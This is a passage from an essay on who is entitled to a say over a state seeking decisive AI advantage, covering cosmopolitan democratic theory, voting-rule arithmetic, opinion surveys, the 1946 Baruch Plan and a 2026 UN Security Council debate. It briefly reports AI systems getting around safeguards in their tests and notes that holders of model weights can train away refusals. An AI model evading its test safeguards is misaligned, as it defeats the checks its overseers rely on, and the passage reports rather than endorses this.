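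The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, under which only people subject to an institution's commands are entitled to a say in how it uses its power. The reasoning is that laws threaten people with force, so those people should share in making them. The Federal Reserve gives Ghanaians no orders, so under this principle they get no vote on its rates. The resulting electorates are much more like existing ones, though the principle can also give foreigners a say. Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that border guards coerce the foreigners they turn away, who should therefore have a say in border policy. American export rules already command some foreign companies, forbidding them to sell China advanced chips made with American technology.

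A state with decisive AI advantage would almost certainly owe everyone a say under both principles. It would affect everyone, and to keep its lead it would have to stop other countries from building comparable AI, by force if necessary. The safety rules that Aschenbrenner wants America to enforce abroad would be commands that bind people in other countries as much as Americans.

A dominant state that issued no commands would be a harder case. The all-affected principle would still apply, but the all-subjected principle would apply only if an unspoken threat counts as subjection. Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, thinks such a threat comes close to subjection. He defines domination as an unchecked capacity to interfere with people, whether or not anyone uses it, and Rost applies this definition to a benevolent superintelligent ruler. On Pettit's view, people in Lagos already have the complaint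 that the European human-rights judges would not hear until somebody controlled them.

If people are entitled to a say over a power that nobody could later remove, they must have that say before the power exists, much as a patient must consent before the anesthetic. That would mean having it while a state is still seeking the advantage, even though the state does not yet command anybody.

### Held's layers of democracy

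The British political theorist David Held gave the fullest account of how people might get such a say. In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), he argued that national elections give voters less and less control over what happens to them, because currency crises, pollution and war cross borders. He proposed adding democratic institutions above the state while keeping the existing ones, and called this cosmopolitan democracy.

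Held used three tests to decide which level of government should handle an issue: how many people it affects, how strongly it affects them, and whether a lower level could deal with it just as well. These tests largely solve Goodin's problem of everyone voting on everything. Leeds would still decide on its bus lanes, but decisions about superintelligence would be made at the highest level, because no country can protect itself from a rival's superintelligence by passing laws at home.

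In the short term, Held wanted a reformed UN with a second chamber, stronger regional parliaments, cross-border referendums and compulsory jurisdiction for international courts. In the long term, he wanted a global parliament with a limited power to raise money, and a gradual transfer of armed force from states to regional and global bodies. This transfer is the most radical part, and critics see it as a step towards a world state. But it is hard to see how a parliament without force could restrain a state with a decisive advantage.

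A world assembly of 700 elected members might make the decisions about AI. If seats were proportional to population, India would have about 124, China 120 and the United States 30. A vote of states in the UN General Assembly would be much easier to arrange, because the General Assembly already exists. Governments could also give each state a veto, as they do whenever they insist on consensus.

Citizens' assemblies bypass governments. Organizers choose ordinary people by lottery, let them question experts and each other, and ask them for recommendations. A Global Assembly of 100 people did this for climate change in 2021. The Living Library, a digest of governance research, summarizes a report with five templates for AI, including an independent global assembly and a series of dialogues in different parts of the world. An assembly of 100 that matched the world's population would include about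 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. It could give a voice to people whose rulers never consult them, but the other eight billion people would not have chosen its members and might see no reason to obey them.

Other participants currently have more influence over AI rules than voters or assemblies do. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) note in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that multinational companies and private standard-setting bodies have prominent roles in making the rules, and they doubt that the affected public will have much influence.

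### One decision under three rules

The table shows what would happen under three voting rules if governments had banned superintelligence, as the Statement asks, and someone proposed lifting the ban. It uses UN population estimates for 2025, counts children as voters, and assumes, unrealistically, that everyone in a country votes the same way.

| Rule | Votes needed to lift the ban | Who could keep it in place | What the United States could do alone |
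|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | just over 4.1 billion of 8.2 billion people | the seven most populous countries together | nothing, with 4.2% of the vote |
| One state, one vote | 97 of 193 UN members | any 97 states | nothing, with one vote in 193 |
| Unanimity of states | all 193 | any single state | keep the ban, but not lift it |

The seven most populous countries are India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. They have 51% of the world's people but fewer than 4% of its states. The 97 smallest states together have under 300 million people, fewer than the United States, but could win any vote decided by a simple majority of states. The UN General Assembly requires a two-thirds majority on important questions, which would let 65 states block a proposal, and the 65 smallest have less than 1% of the world's population. If the vote had to be unanimous,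 Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, could block a proposal supported by the states where the other 8.2 billion live.

The results change if the question is whether to *impose* a ban. A unanimity rule preserves the status quo, so the United States or China could block the ban alone. This is roughly the current situation, because no ban exists and a treaty binds only the states that accept it. As long as nothing restrains the leading states, a veto for every country protects them, even though it sounds like the best protection for small countries.

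Majority rule has a different weakness, which is that a majority of the world's people could vote to let one state dominate everyone, including the minority who objected. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who gets a vote, but that democracy's own logic limits what they may vote on. A reasonable limit would be that no electorate may appoint a ruler whom later electorates can't remove. That would rule out decisive advantage, even if 90% of humanity supported it, as well as a world authority that nobody could dismiss.

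One could also give more votes to people with more at stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, examine a rule under which the weight of a person's vote on a decision rises with its effect on her interests compared with its effect on others. If the danger is extinction, nearly everyone's weight would be similar. If the danger is American dominance, Malawians might get heavier votes than Americans, but only after somebody had measured their stakes, and the two sides would never agree on the measurement. Another rule they discuss gives everyone the same quantity of voting power to spend as they like across different decisions. A Malawian could then save hers for superintelligence and skip the bus lanes, without any official having to assess her interests. (Forethought has proposed weighting votes by country within a coalition of democracies, which would leave her out.)

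### Whether eight billion people can be a democracy

Robert Dahl, a leading democratic theorist of the twentieth century, endorsed the all-affected principle in 1970 as probably the best general rule for inclusion. But in his 1999 essay *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?*, he argued fairly firmly that they cannot. He observed that even in old democracies, voters have little control over foreign policy because the issues are remote and hard to follow, and international organizations are more remote still. As a political unit grows, each person's vote counts for less, and members' interests differ more, so it gets harder to say what would be good for all of them. Dahl thought that international organizations were systems of bargaining among officials, which might be worth having but should not be called democratic.

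The size of the constituencies supports his argument. Each member of a 700-seat world assembly would represent nearly 12 million people, about fifteen times as many as a member of the US House of Representatives does. Few constituents would ever meet their representative, and most could not read their representative's speeches in the original language.

Dahl's comparison, though, is with a national democracy whose citizens already have a vote. The girl in Azerbaijan has no vote on American AI policy, so even one vote in 8.2 billion would be an improvement. Voters would also find it easier to decide a single question, such as whether to lift a ban, than to run a government. But if the world voted yes, Dahl's objection would apply fully again, because somebody would have to supervise the superintelligence every day, and this would surely be officials bargaining with one another.

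In *Against Global Democracy* (2010), David Miller, who defended special duties to one's own nation, objects to a world electorate. He thinks that in a democracy, besides voting, people have to listen to each other's reasons, and the losers have to accept laws they dislike because they trust the winners to do the same another time. In his view, a common nationality helps produce that trust, and humanity has no equivalent. The euro crisis is some evidence for his view. Many German voters bitterly resented lending Greece money, even though the two countries had belonged to the same union for nearly thirty years when the crisis began.

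India is a counterexample, since hundreds of millions of people with different religions and 22 officially recognized languages vote in the same elections. Its institutions may have helped create the trust. *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024) makes the related point that the reasons that once justified putting neighbors into one electorate may now justify adding people much farther away. But India also started with a shared struggle for independence, and humanity as a whole has had nothing comparable.

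Miller's objection applies much more to a vote to redistribute money than to a vote to refuse something. A world assembly that taxed Canadians to pay Bolivians would need a lot of trust, but Bolivians can refuse to live under another country's superintelligence without trusting anyone. Miller also values national self-determination, which would not survive a foreign power able to overrule every government. His reasons for opposing a world parliament are therefore also reasons for opposing decisive advantage.

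Another problem with votes of states is that many governments do not represent their people. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates political systems, classed 91 countries as autocracies and 88 as democracies in 2024, and found that 72% of the world's population lived in the autocracies. That share includes India, whose classification many Indians would dispute, and it falls to about 54% if India is not counted as an autocracy. A General Assembly vote against American dominance might therefore mostly reflect what rulers want for themselves.

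Sometimes that would not matter much. A dictator who fears being overpowered by a foreign superintelligence shares an interest with his subjects, and his vote may protect them by accident. On other questions their interests conflict. He may accept a foreign power dominating the world if it promises to keep him in office and sells him its surveillance systems. A vote of states is therefore a poor substitute for consent, though a state that ignored such a vote would have even less evidence of consent.

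### What people have said

Surveys can at least reach some people whom governments don't represent. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war, and asked them to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international, so the researchers could work out how much support each feature attracted.

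Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. They preferred international rules to national ones by only about three points, most clearly for military AI. That preference came from Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. So the two publics whose governments might gain a decisive advantage were the least interested in sharing control. *Empowering Affected Interests* describes the same reluctance in nineteenth-century Britain, where voters resisted extending the franchise because each new voter diluted their power.

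Americans are not especially keen on the race, however. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. These results show some support for a slower pace, but not whether Americans would let foreigners vote on it.

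Opinion in other rich countries is more divided than the Statement's supporters might hope. In a Politico poll of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, 45% to 51% of respondents in each country wanted AI development to slow down and 31% to 40% wanted more powerful models, according to a Russian-language summary, *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* (Vesti.az, 2026). Among Trump's voters, 44% wanted to slow down and 40% thought America must not fall behind, even at extra risk. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, and found opinion on military AI "conditionally permissive".

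People elsewhere seem more hopeful. In *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, Chalfant (2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feeling about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that Southeast Asians were the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. A worldwide vote might therefore favor AI more than a European one would. But feeling positive about current AI is different from wanting superintelligence, let alone superintelligence controlled by Washington or Beijing. No large cross-national survey seems to have asked whether any single state should have that much power.

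Global Dialogues, run by the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, is the closest thing to a standing world consultation. The group's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, using AI software to collect their reasons as well as their opinions. Its *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that an eighth round, on how to share the wealth that AI creates, reached 1,041 people in 64 countries. A sample of that size may give a rough picture of world opinion, but an average of 16 people per country is far too few to establish what the people of any one small country would accept.

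## An offer to give up a monopoly: the Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 until August 1949. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The United States promised to dispose of its own bombs once this system worked. The Soviet Union did not accept the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode with AI in mind because it is a rare case of influential people seriously considering whether their own state should give up a technological monopoly.

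The monopoly fell well short of a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, one American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and President Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. A 1972 study for the US Congress records that the Army had also discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946. The Soviet Union kept far more troops in Europe than the Western powers did. The United States could have destroyed several cities but could not have ruled the world, so it was offering to give up a head start, which is a smaller sacrifice than giving up world domination would be.

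### The case for world government

Albert Einstein set out a cosmopolitan position in the autumn of 1945, in a magazine article that the broadcaster Raymond Swing wrote up for him. He thought war was inevitable as long as powerful sovereign states existed. Time's *Einstein on Politics* quotes him proposing that the United States announce it was ready to commit the secret of the bomb to a world government, which it would found with the Soviet Union and Britain. He did not want the secret to go to the United Nations, which lacked a world government's authority over its members. Until a world government existed, he accepted an American monopoly as a temporary trust, and wanted the United States to make clear that it was not keeping the secret for the sake of its own power.

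He admitted that a world government might be tyrannical, but he feared war more. He warned that without an agreement, wars would end with one power dominating everyone else by military strength (article reprint held by the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past).

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that people who planned to hand over the atomic secret misunderstood it. In *The Atomic Issue*, Niebuhr (1945) pointed out that scientists had known the underlying principles for decades and that only a fraction of the procedure was secret. A government could transfer mines and factories to an international body, but it could not take back what foreign physicists already knew.

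In March 1946, a federation of atomic scientists published *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described a similar bomb exploding over Manhattan. *One World or None* mainly argued that there was no defense against the bomb and no country could keep it to itself for long, so all countries needed some form of common control. Americans could accept this argument without any concern for foreigners, which probably helped it spread.

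Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, also wanted a world government. In articles and speeches from 1945 onward, he argued that America should use its monopoly while it lasted to press the Soviet Union into accepting one, if necessary by threatening war. He expected Moscow to give way. Scholars still argue about whether he was advocating preventive war. Russell later denied it, then conceded that in a sense he had. Zaidi and Dafoe quote one listener who remembered him concluding that America should attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

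Russell gave Russian lives the same weight as British ones. He thought that a war between two nuclear powers would eventually come and would kill far more people than an early war against one power without the bomb. Equal concern for everyone's welfare led him to recommend that one state coerce another. Someone who objects to domination itself could not accept this so easily, since the Soviet public would have had no say in the threat. Russell's plan also depended on the doubtful prediction that Moscow would give in. If it had refused, Zaidi and Dafoe estimate, the war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, and the Red Army would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year.

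### An authority that would own the mines

In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee turned to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company in Tennessee. Oppenheimer supplied most of the physics, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks of nearly full-time work, the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

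The consultants began by rejecting a ban on atomic weapons verified by inspectors, and they used uranium mining to explain why. If every country may mine uranium, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out what its owners plan to do with the ore. If only an international authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owners intend. This argument, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, applies equally well to refineries and reactors.

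The consultants therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the mines and stockpiles and operate all the dangerous plants. It would also do research on explosives so that it could recognize a secret bomb project. Countries could still run power stations, using uranium or plutonium that the Authority had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope to spoil it for bombs. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that denaturing offered little protection.

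The most interesting part of the plan was its safeguard in case the Authority failed. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance". If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would be alerted and could seize the plants on theirs, so nobody would start the ensuing arms race far ahead. Cosmopolitans who want to prevent decisive advantage can learn from this safeguard because it would have worked even if members stopped obeying the Authority.

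The transition to international control was harder. Acheson's committee said in its covering letter that the plan would require America to stop making bombs at some stage, but not necessarily when the Authority began work, and that the American government must decide when. The consultants added that most of the important facilities would remain on American soil during the transition, so the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down before it was complete (the chapter is also reproduced by Atomic Archive). The advantage that reassured Americans was bound to alarm the Soviet government.

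### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of their work. On 14 June 1946 he addressed the new twelve-member UN Atomic Energy Commission as "My Fellow Citizens of the World". The full speech is in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

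Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also demanded swift and certain punishment for any country that broke the rules. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such punishment in the Security Council, so Baruch insisted that the veto not apply to atomic violations. Under his plan, the Authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium. America would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the whole system, including the punishments, was in operation.

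Baruch's stand on the veto took up much of the debate that followed, but it probably mattered little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty and started building bombs, the only real sanction would be war, which other countries could wage without the Security Council's permission.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which reversed Baruch's order by putting disarmament first. Every country would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so only it would have to destroy any.

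The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that earlier bans had failed. According to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, he mentioned poisoned wells, dum-dum bullets and the 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare, whose signatories had kept large stocks anyway. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports Gromyko's answer that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee peace.

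On 30 December 1946, the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, its abstention ended the plan's chances. OSTI's *International Control*, a history by the US Department of Energy, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, though talks continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about sixteen years earlier than General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the American project, had usually predicted.

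### Why it failed

One explanation is that Baruch's order of steps left the weaker side exposed. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, said in 1946 that Moscow's only two cards were America's ignorance of Soviet research and of Soviet uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before America decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have stopped after the survey with its bombs intact and a much better list of targets. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, complained that America could go on making bombs for most of the process.

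Gromyko's proposed sequence had the same fault in reverse. It would have removed America's bombs within three months, while Soviet troops stayed in central Europe and nobody checked what Soviet physicists were doing.

Distrust could lead either side to refuse an agreement it preferred to an arms race. Suppose each side values a working agreement at 1, an open arms race at 0.5, and being cheated after going first at 0. Going first then makes sense only if the other side is more than 50% likely to keep its word. If Stalin saw a 10% chance that America would really surrender its bombs, accepting Baruch's plan was worth 0.1 to him and refusing it was worth 0.5, so he would have refused.

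Smaller steps can reduce the risk. For instance, America could have halted production at the start and then scrapped its bombs a few at a time as the survey advanced. But a survey is harder to divide into small steps than a stockpile, because once inspectors have found a secret factory, their governments know where it is, whatever happens to the treaty.

The second explanation concerns inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have revealed enough to reassure the Americans without seeming to Moscow to threaten its existence. Stalin did not want foreigners travelling around the country. Gromyko said in March 1947 that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. But the Soviet position was more flexible than this suggests. Stalin's papers, which the historian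 David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, after a Soviet scientist had warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The offer may have been purely for show, since a veto could have stopped the inspectors from achieving anything.

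A third group of historians thinks that neither government wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, and Baruch preferred no deal to large concessions because he expected America to stay ahead for decades. In July 1946, while the commission was discussing how to abolish atomic weapons, the US Navy exploded two of them at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

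This last explanation seems the strongest for the Soviet side. Stalin apparently did not much fear an arms race, so changing the order of the plan's steps would probably not have won him over. But Gromyko's recollection also shows why the explanations are hard to separate. If Stalin wanted a bomb partly because he was sure that America would keep its own, then distrust was one cause of his unwillingness. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. They think it might have succeeded if the two countries had been equally strong, or if Stalin had died in 1945 and a more accommodating leader had succeeded him. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single case.

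### What this means for the cosmopolitan argument

Almost no one in 1946 publicly defended a permanent American monopoly. Truman had declared in October 1945 that no nation could long maintain, or "morally defend", a monopoly of the peaceful benefits of atomic energy, as quoted in the study for Congress. The UN General Assembly had set up the Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote. Baruch spoke of the peoples of the world, and Gromyko's plan called violations a crime against humanity. This agreement did not produce a treaty. The moral argument may still have been right, but people who make it today should not expect that winning it will be enough to secure a treaty.

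The offer itself is better evidence for the cosmopolitan side, because it shows that a leading state may propose to give up its lead. But the Americans who made it mostly believed they would lose the monopoly anyway. The consultants wrote that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, so America would be trading a temporary advantage for lasting protection. Groves, who expected the monopoly to last, saw much less need for a bargain. A government that expected superintelligence to keep it ahead forever would have even less reason to make one.

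Such a government would also have to decide whether to share the technology before or after verifying what others are doing, the question that divided Baruch and Gromyko. Sharing first may arm a rival that then cheats, while verifying first requires the others to reveal their secrets to a state that can still overpower them. The principle that no state may dominate does not settle which side should take this risk, but it suggests that the stronger side should bear more of it, since that side has more protection if the deal collapses.

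The American monopoly ended when a rival built its own bomb. The arsenals then grew from a few hundred weapons to many thousands, and people in countries without nuclear weapons lived with the danger of a war between countries that had them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took on narrower tasks than Baruch's Authority, chiefly promoting civilian nuclear power and checking that countries did not divert nuclear material to weapons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that such partial measures may be far more feasible for AI than a single monopoly. That may well be true, but the nuclear measures mostly restrained countries without bombs and let the leaders keep theirs, whereas cosmopolitans want a rule that also binds the leaders.

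### Where AI differs

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so it could promise to hand them over. Today's most advanced AI belongs to companies. Before making an offer like Baruch's, a president would have to take control of several of the world's most valuable firms, or regulate them so tightly that their ownership no longer mattered much.

A more basic difficulty is that a company that surrenders a model, unlike a country that surrenders a bomb, may still have a copy on another machine. "Destroy first" therefore means little for AI, because no inspector could be sure that every copy was gone. Sharing first is also riskier than it was with nuclear technology, because a government that received a copy could keep running it after the agreement collapsed. AI also has no reliable equivalent of denatured uranium. Developers train models to refuse dangerous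 requests, but people who hold a model's files can often remove the refusals with further training.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) is pessimistic for a related reason. It contrasts atomic bombs, which are expensive to build and hard to hide, with weaponized AI, which is likely to be neither. This is a fair description of running a stolen or small model, but it fits the most advanced systems less well, because building them takes data centers that use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space.

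Those data centers depend on advanced chips, which only a handful of companies can make and which are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. An authority on the Acheson-Lilienthal model could license the factories and track each chip, so that an unregistered data center would be as suspicious as an unregistered mine. But Groves tried to corner the uranium supply and failed. He claimed in December 1945 that America and its allies controlled 97% of world output, yet the Soviet Union turned to poorer ores at home and in Eastern Europe and had its bomb less than four years later. China has similar reasons to build its own chip industry, although an advanced chip factory is much harder to reproduce than a mine.

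Finally, nobody has a monopoly on advanced AI. Since American and Chinese models are only months apart, both sides could stop at the same time, and neither would have to scrap a weapon that the other had never had. This is close to the equality that Zaidi and Dafoe thought might have saved the Baruch Plan. An offer that froze the present ranking could still fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a warning by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

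Negotiators in 1946 also had photographs of Hiroshima, while the worst dangers of AI remain predictions. Once a country could strike back after any nuclear attack, additional bombs gave it little extra protection. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI, so a government slightly ahead could always hope that one more year of racing would be enough.

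## Who would enforce it: the Security Council meeting of September 2026

In September 2026 the United States rejected international control of AI at the United Nations, where it had proposed international control of atomic energy eighty years earlier. At France's invitation, the Security Council met on 23 September to discuss AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could endanger humanity as a whole if people managed it badly. Both men asked governments to set safeguards and to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country, according to Borenstein and Peltz's Associated Press report, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026).

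Their second request is nearly the same as the cosmopolitan claim. Amodei's practical proposals were narrower. He wanted governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. A state could follow all three proposals and still be far ahead of everyone else.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that Britain would make control of AI a central issue when it chairs the G20, the forum of large economies, in 2027, and would seek a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control did not justify a pause or a "new global governance structure". He instead invited America's allies to share in the technology's benefits, but did not offer them a share of control over it.

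China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned of unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony" and of cliques that made other countries take sides. *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), the fuller version of the Associated Press story, reports that he recommended open-source models. Anyone can download and run such a model, so this would spread access to AI, but, like an intellectual commons, it would not hold back a state with far more chips. China also has an obvious interest in complaining about hegemony while it is slightly behind in AI.

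### The rest of the week, and the autumn

Two days before the council met, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued an appeal to keep the most advanced AI under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the text of the appeal, mentions AI systems that had recently got around the safeguards in their tests. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries, though news reports often call the appeal a declaration by 22 countries. By 25 September, 26 countries had joined, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026), which describes the appeal as a call for compulsory safety tests and independent audits. The United States and China did not join.

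On 22 September, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used his farewell address to the General Assembly to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI and a multilateral framework for managing its risks. Less than an hour later, President Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* for the Associated Press. Trump said the people who now feared AI were the ones who had predicted doom from global warming. He promised that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Because the department answers to the American president, its oversight might reassure Americans but does not protect Nigerians from American power.

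Guterres had put the cosmopolitan case more directly in July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that governing AI could not be left to "a handful of countries or companies" and that all nations should take part, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Much of what he proposed was help for poorer countries, including a Global Fund for AI and a network of training centers, which more than 20 countries had offered to support. The World AI Cooperation Organization that China had proposed a year earlier also focused more on access and cooperation than on limiting the strongest states.

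President Xi arrived in Washington on the day of the council meeting. He and Trump agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents and to use Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence", according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Geo News' *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported that they also planned to meet again in November at a summit in China. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't restrict either government and includes no other country.

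On 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies met in Paris and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out how Britain would act on Miliband's promise. In an appeal that his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact. Burnham's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI, but, like Türk's red lines, it doesn't specify which humans.

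Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the UN was not leading on AI but had not yet been shut out. That seems about right, because the Security Council can impose duties on most countries, but the United States and China can each veto any resolution aimed at them.

### Whether justice needs a sovereign

Critics can take all this as proof that the cosmopolitan claim is empty. Their enforcement objection usually conflates three claims: that peoples have no duties of justice to each other without a shared sovereign, that nobody can be required to do the impossible, and that a state which holds back alone only lets a worse one take the lead.

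The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave two reasons for the claim about sovereignty in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). The first comes from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people can live by rules of justice only if they can rely on others to keep them, which takes a ruler with the power to punish. The second develops an idea of Rawls's. A state makes laws in its citizens' name and forces them to obey, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. No authority has this relationship with all of humanity. In Nagel's view, Norway therefore does not owe Malawians a fair share of its wealth as a matter of justice, although it should help them if they are starving.

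If Nagel is right, cosmopolitans must give up a good deal, including Beitz's argument that fair distribution applies across the world economy. But Nagel also held that everyone has certain basic rights, such as rights against violence and enslavement, that do not depend on a shared government. A ship's captain may not fire on strangers at sea, even if no navy is there to stop him. A state that risks foreigners' lives in a reckless race, or intends to disarm them by force, violates duties of this kind.

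A careful state that left foreigners at its mercy but unharmed is harder to accuse on these grounds, as it was under the climate rulings. But if that state began to enforce its own AI rules around the world, and claimed to do so for everyone's good, it would stand in much the same relation to humanity as a government does to its citizens. By Nagel's reasoning it would then owe everyone justice, and the objection that there is no world sovereign would be little defence, because the state would be trying to become one.

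### What people can be required to do

The claim about impossibility rests on the principle that "ought implies can". A bystander who cannot swim has no duty to swim to a drowning child. Likewise, if nobody could ever stop states from seeking decisive advantage, a rule against it might seem pointless.

The philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith examined what "can" means here in *Political Feasibility* (2012). They distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, which rule a proposal out, from soft ones, such as a country's economy, institutions and culture, which only make success less likely. People can often loosen soft constraints with time and effort. Political feasibility is therefore mostly a matter of degree and depends on how likely people are to succeed if they try. Gilabert adds that people sometimes have a duty to increase what they can do. For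 example, the bystander who cannot swim should at least look for a rope.

The United States and China could each stop seeking mastery through AI by closing their laboratories, though at great expense. Kratsios told the Security Council that his government did not want new global rules. It was still able to accept them. David Estlund argues more generally that being unwilling to do something does not excuse failing to do it. His example is a man who leaves his garbage by the road because he is too selfish to take it to the dump.

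This answers the objection for the leading states, but less fully for everyone else. Malawi alone cannot make the United States hold back, so Malawians may have a justified complaint but be unable to act on it unless enough other states are willing to join them.

### Holding back alone

Aschenbrenner relies on the remaining claim, which is the hardest to answer. If America stops and China does not, China may gain a decisive advantage, which most Americans and many other people would think worse than an American one.

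In 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty that would enact the prohibition. They think an American pause might gain only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the others, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

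Cosmopolitans can reply that the duty depends on what others do. Hobbes himself wrote that a man should be willing to give up his right to everything "when others are so too", and that he need not make himself prey to people who keep theirs. A gunman at a card table may keep his revolver while the other players keep theirs, but he must put it down if they put theirs down, and he wrongs them if he refuses even to discuss it.

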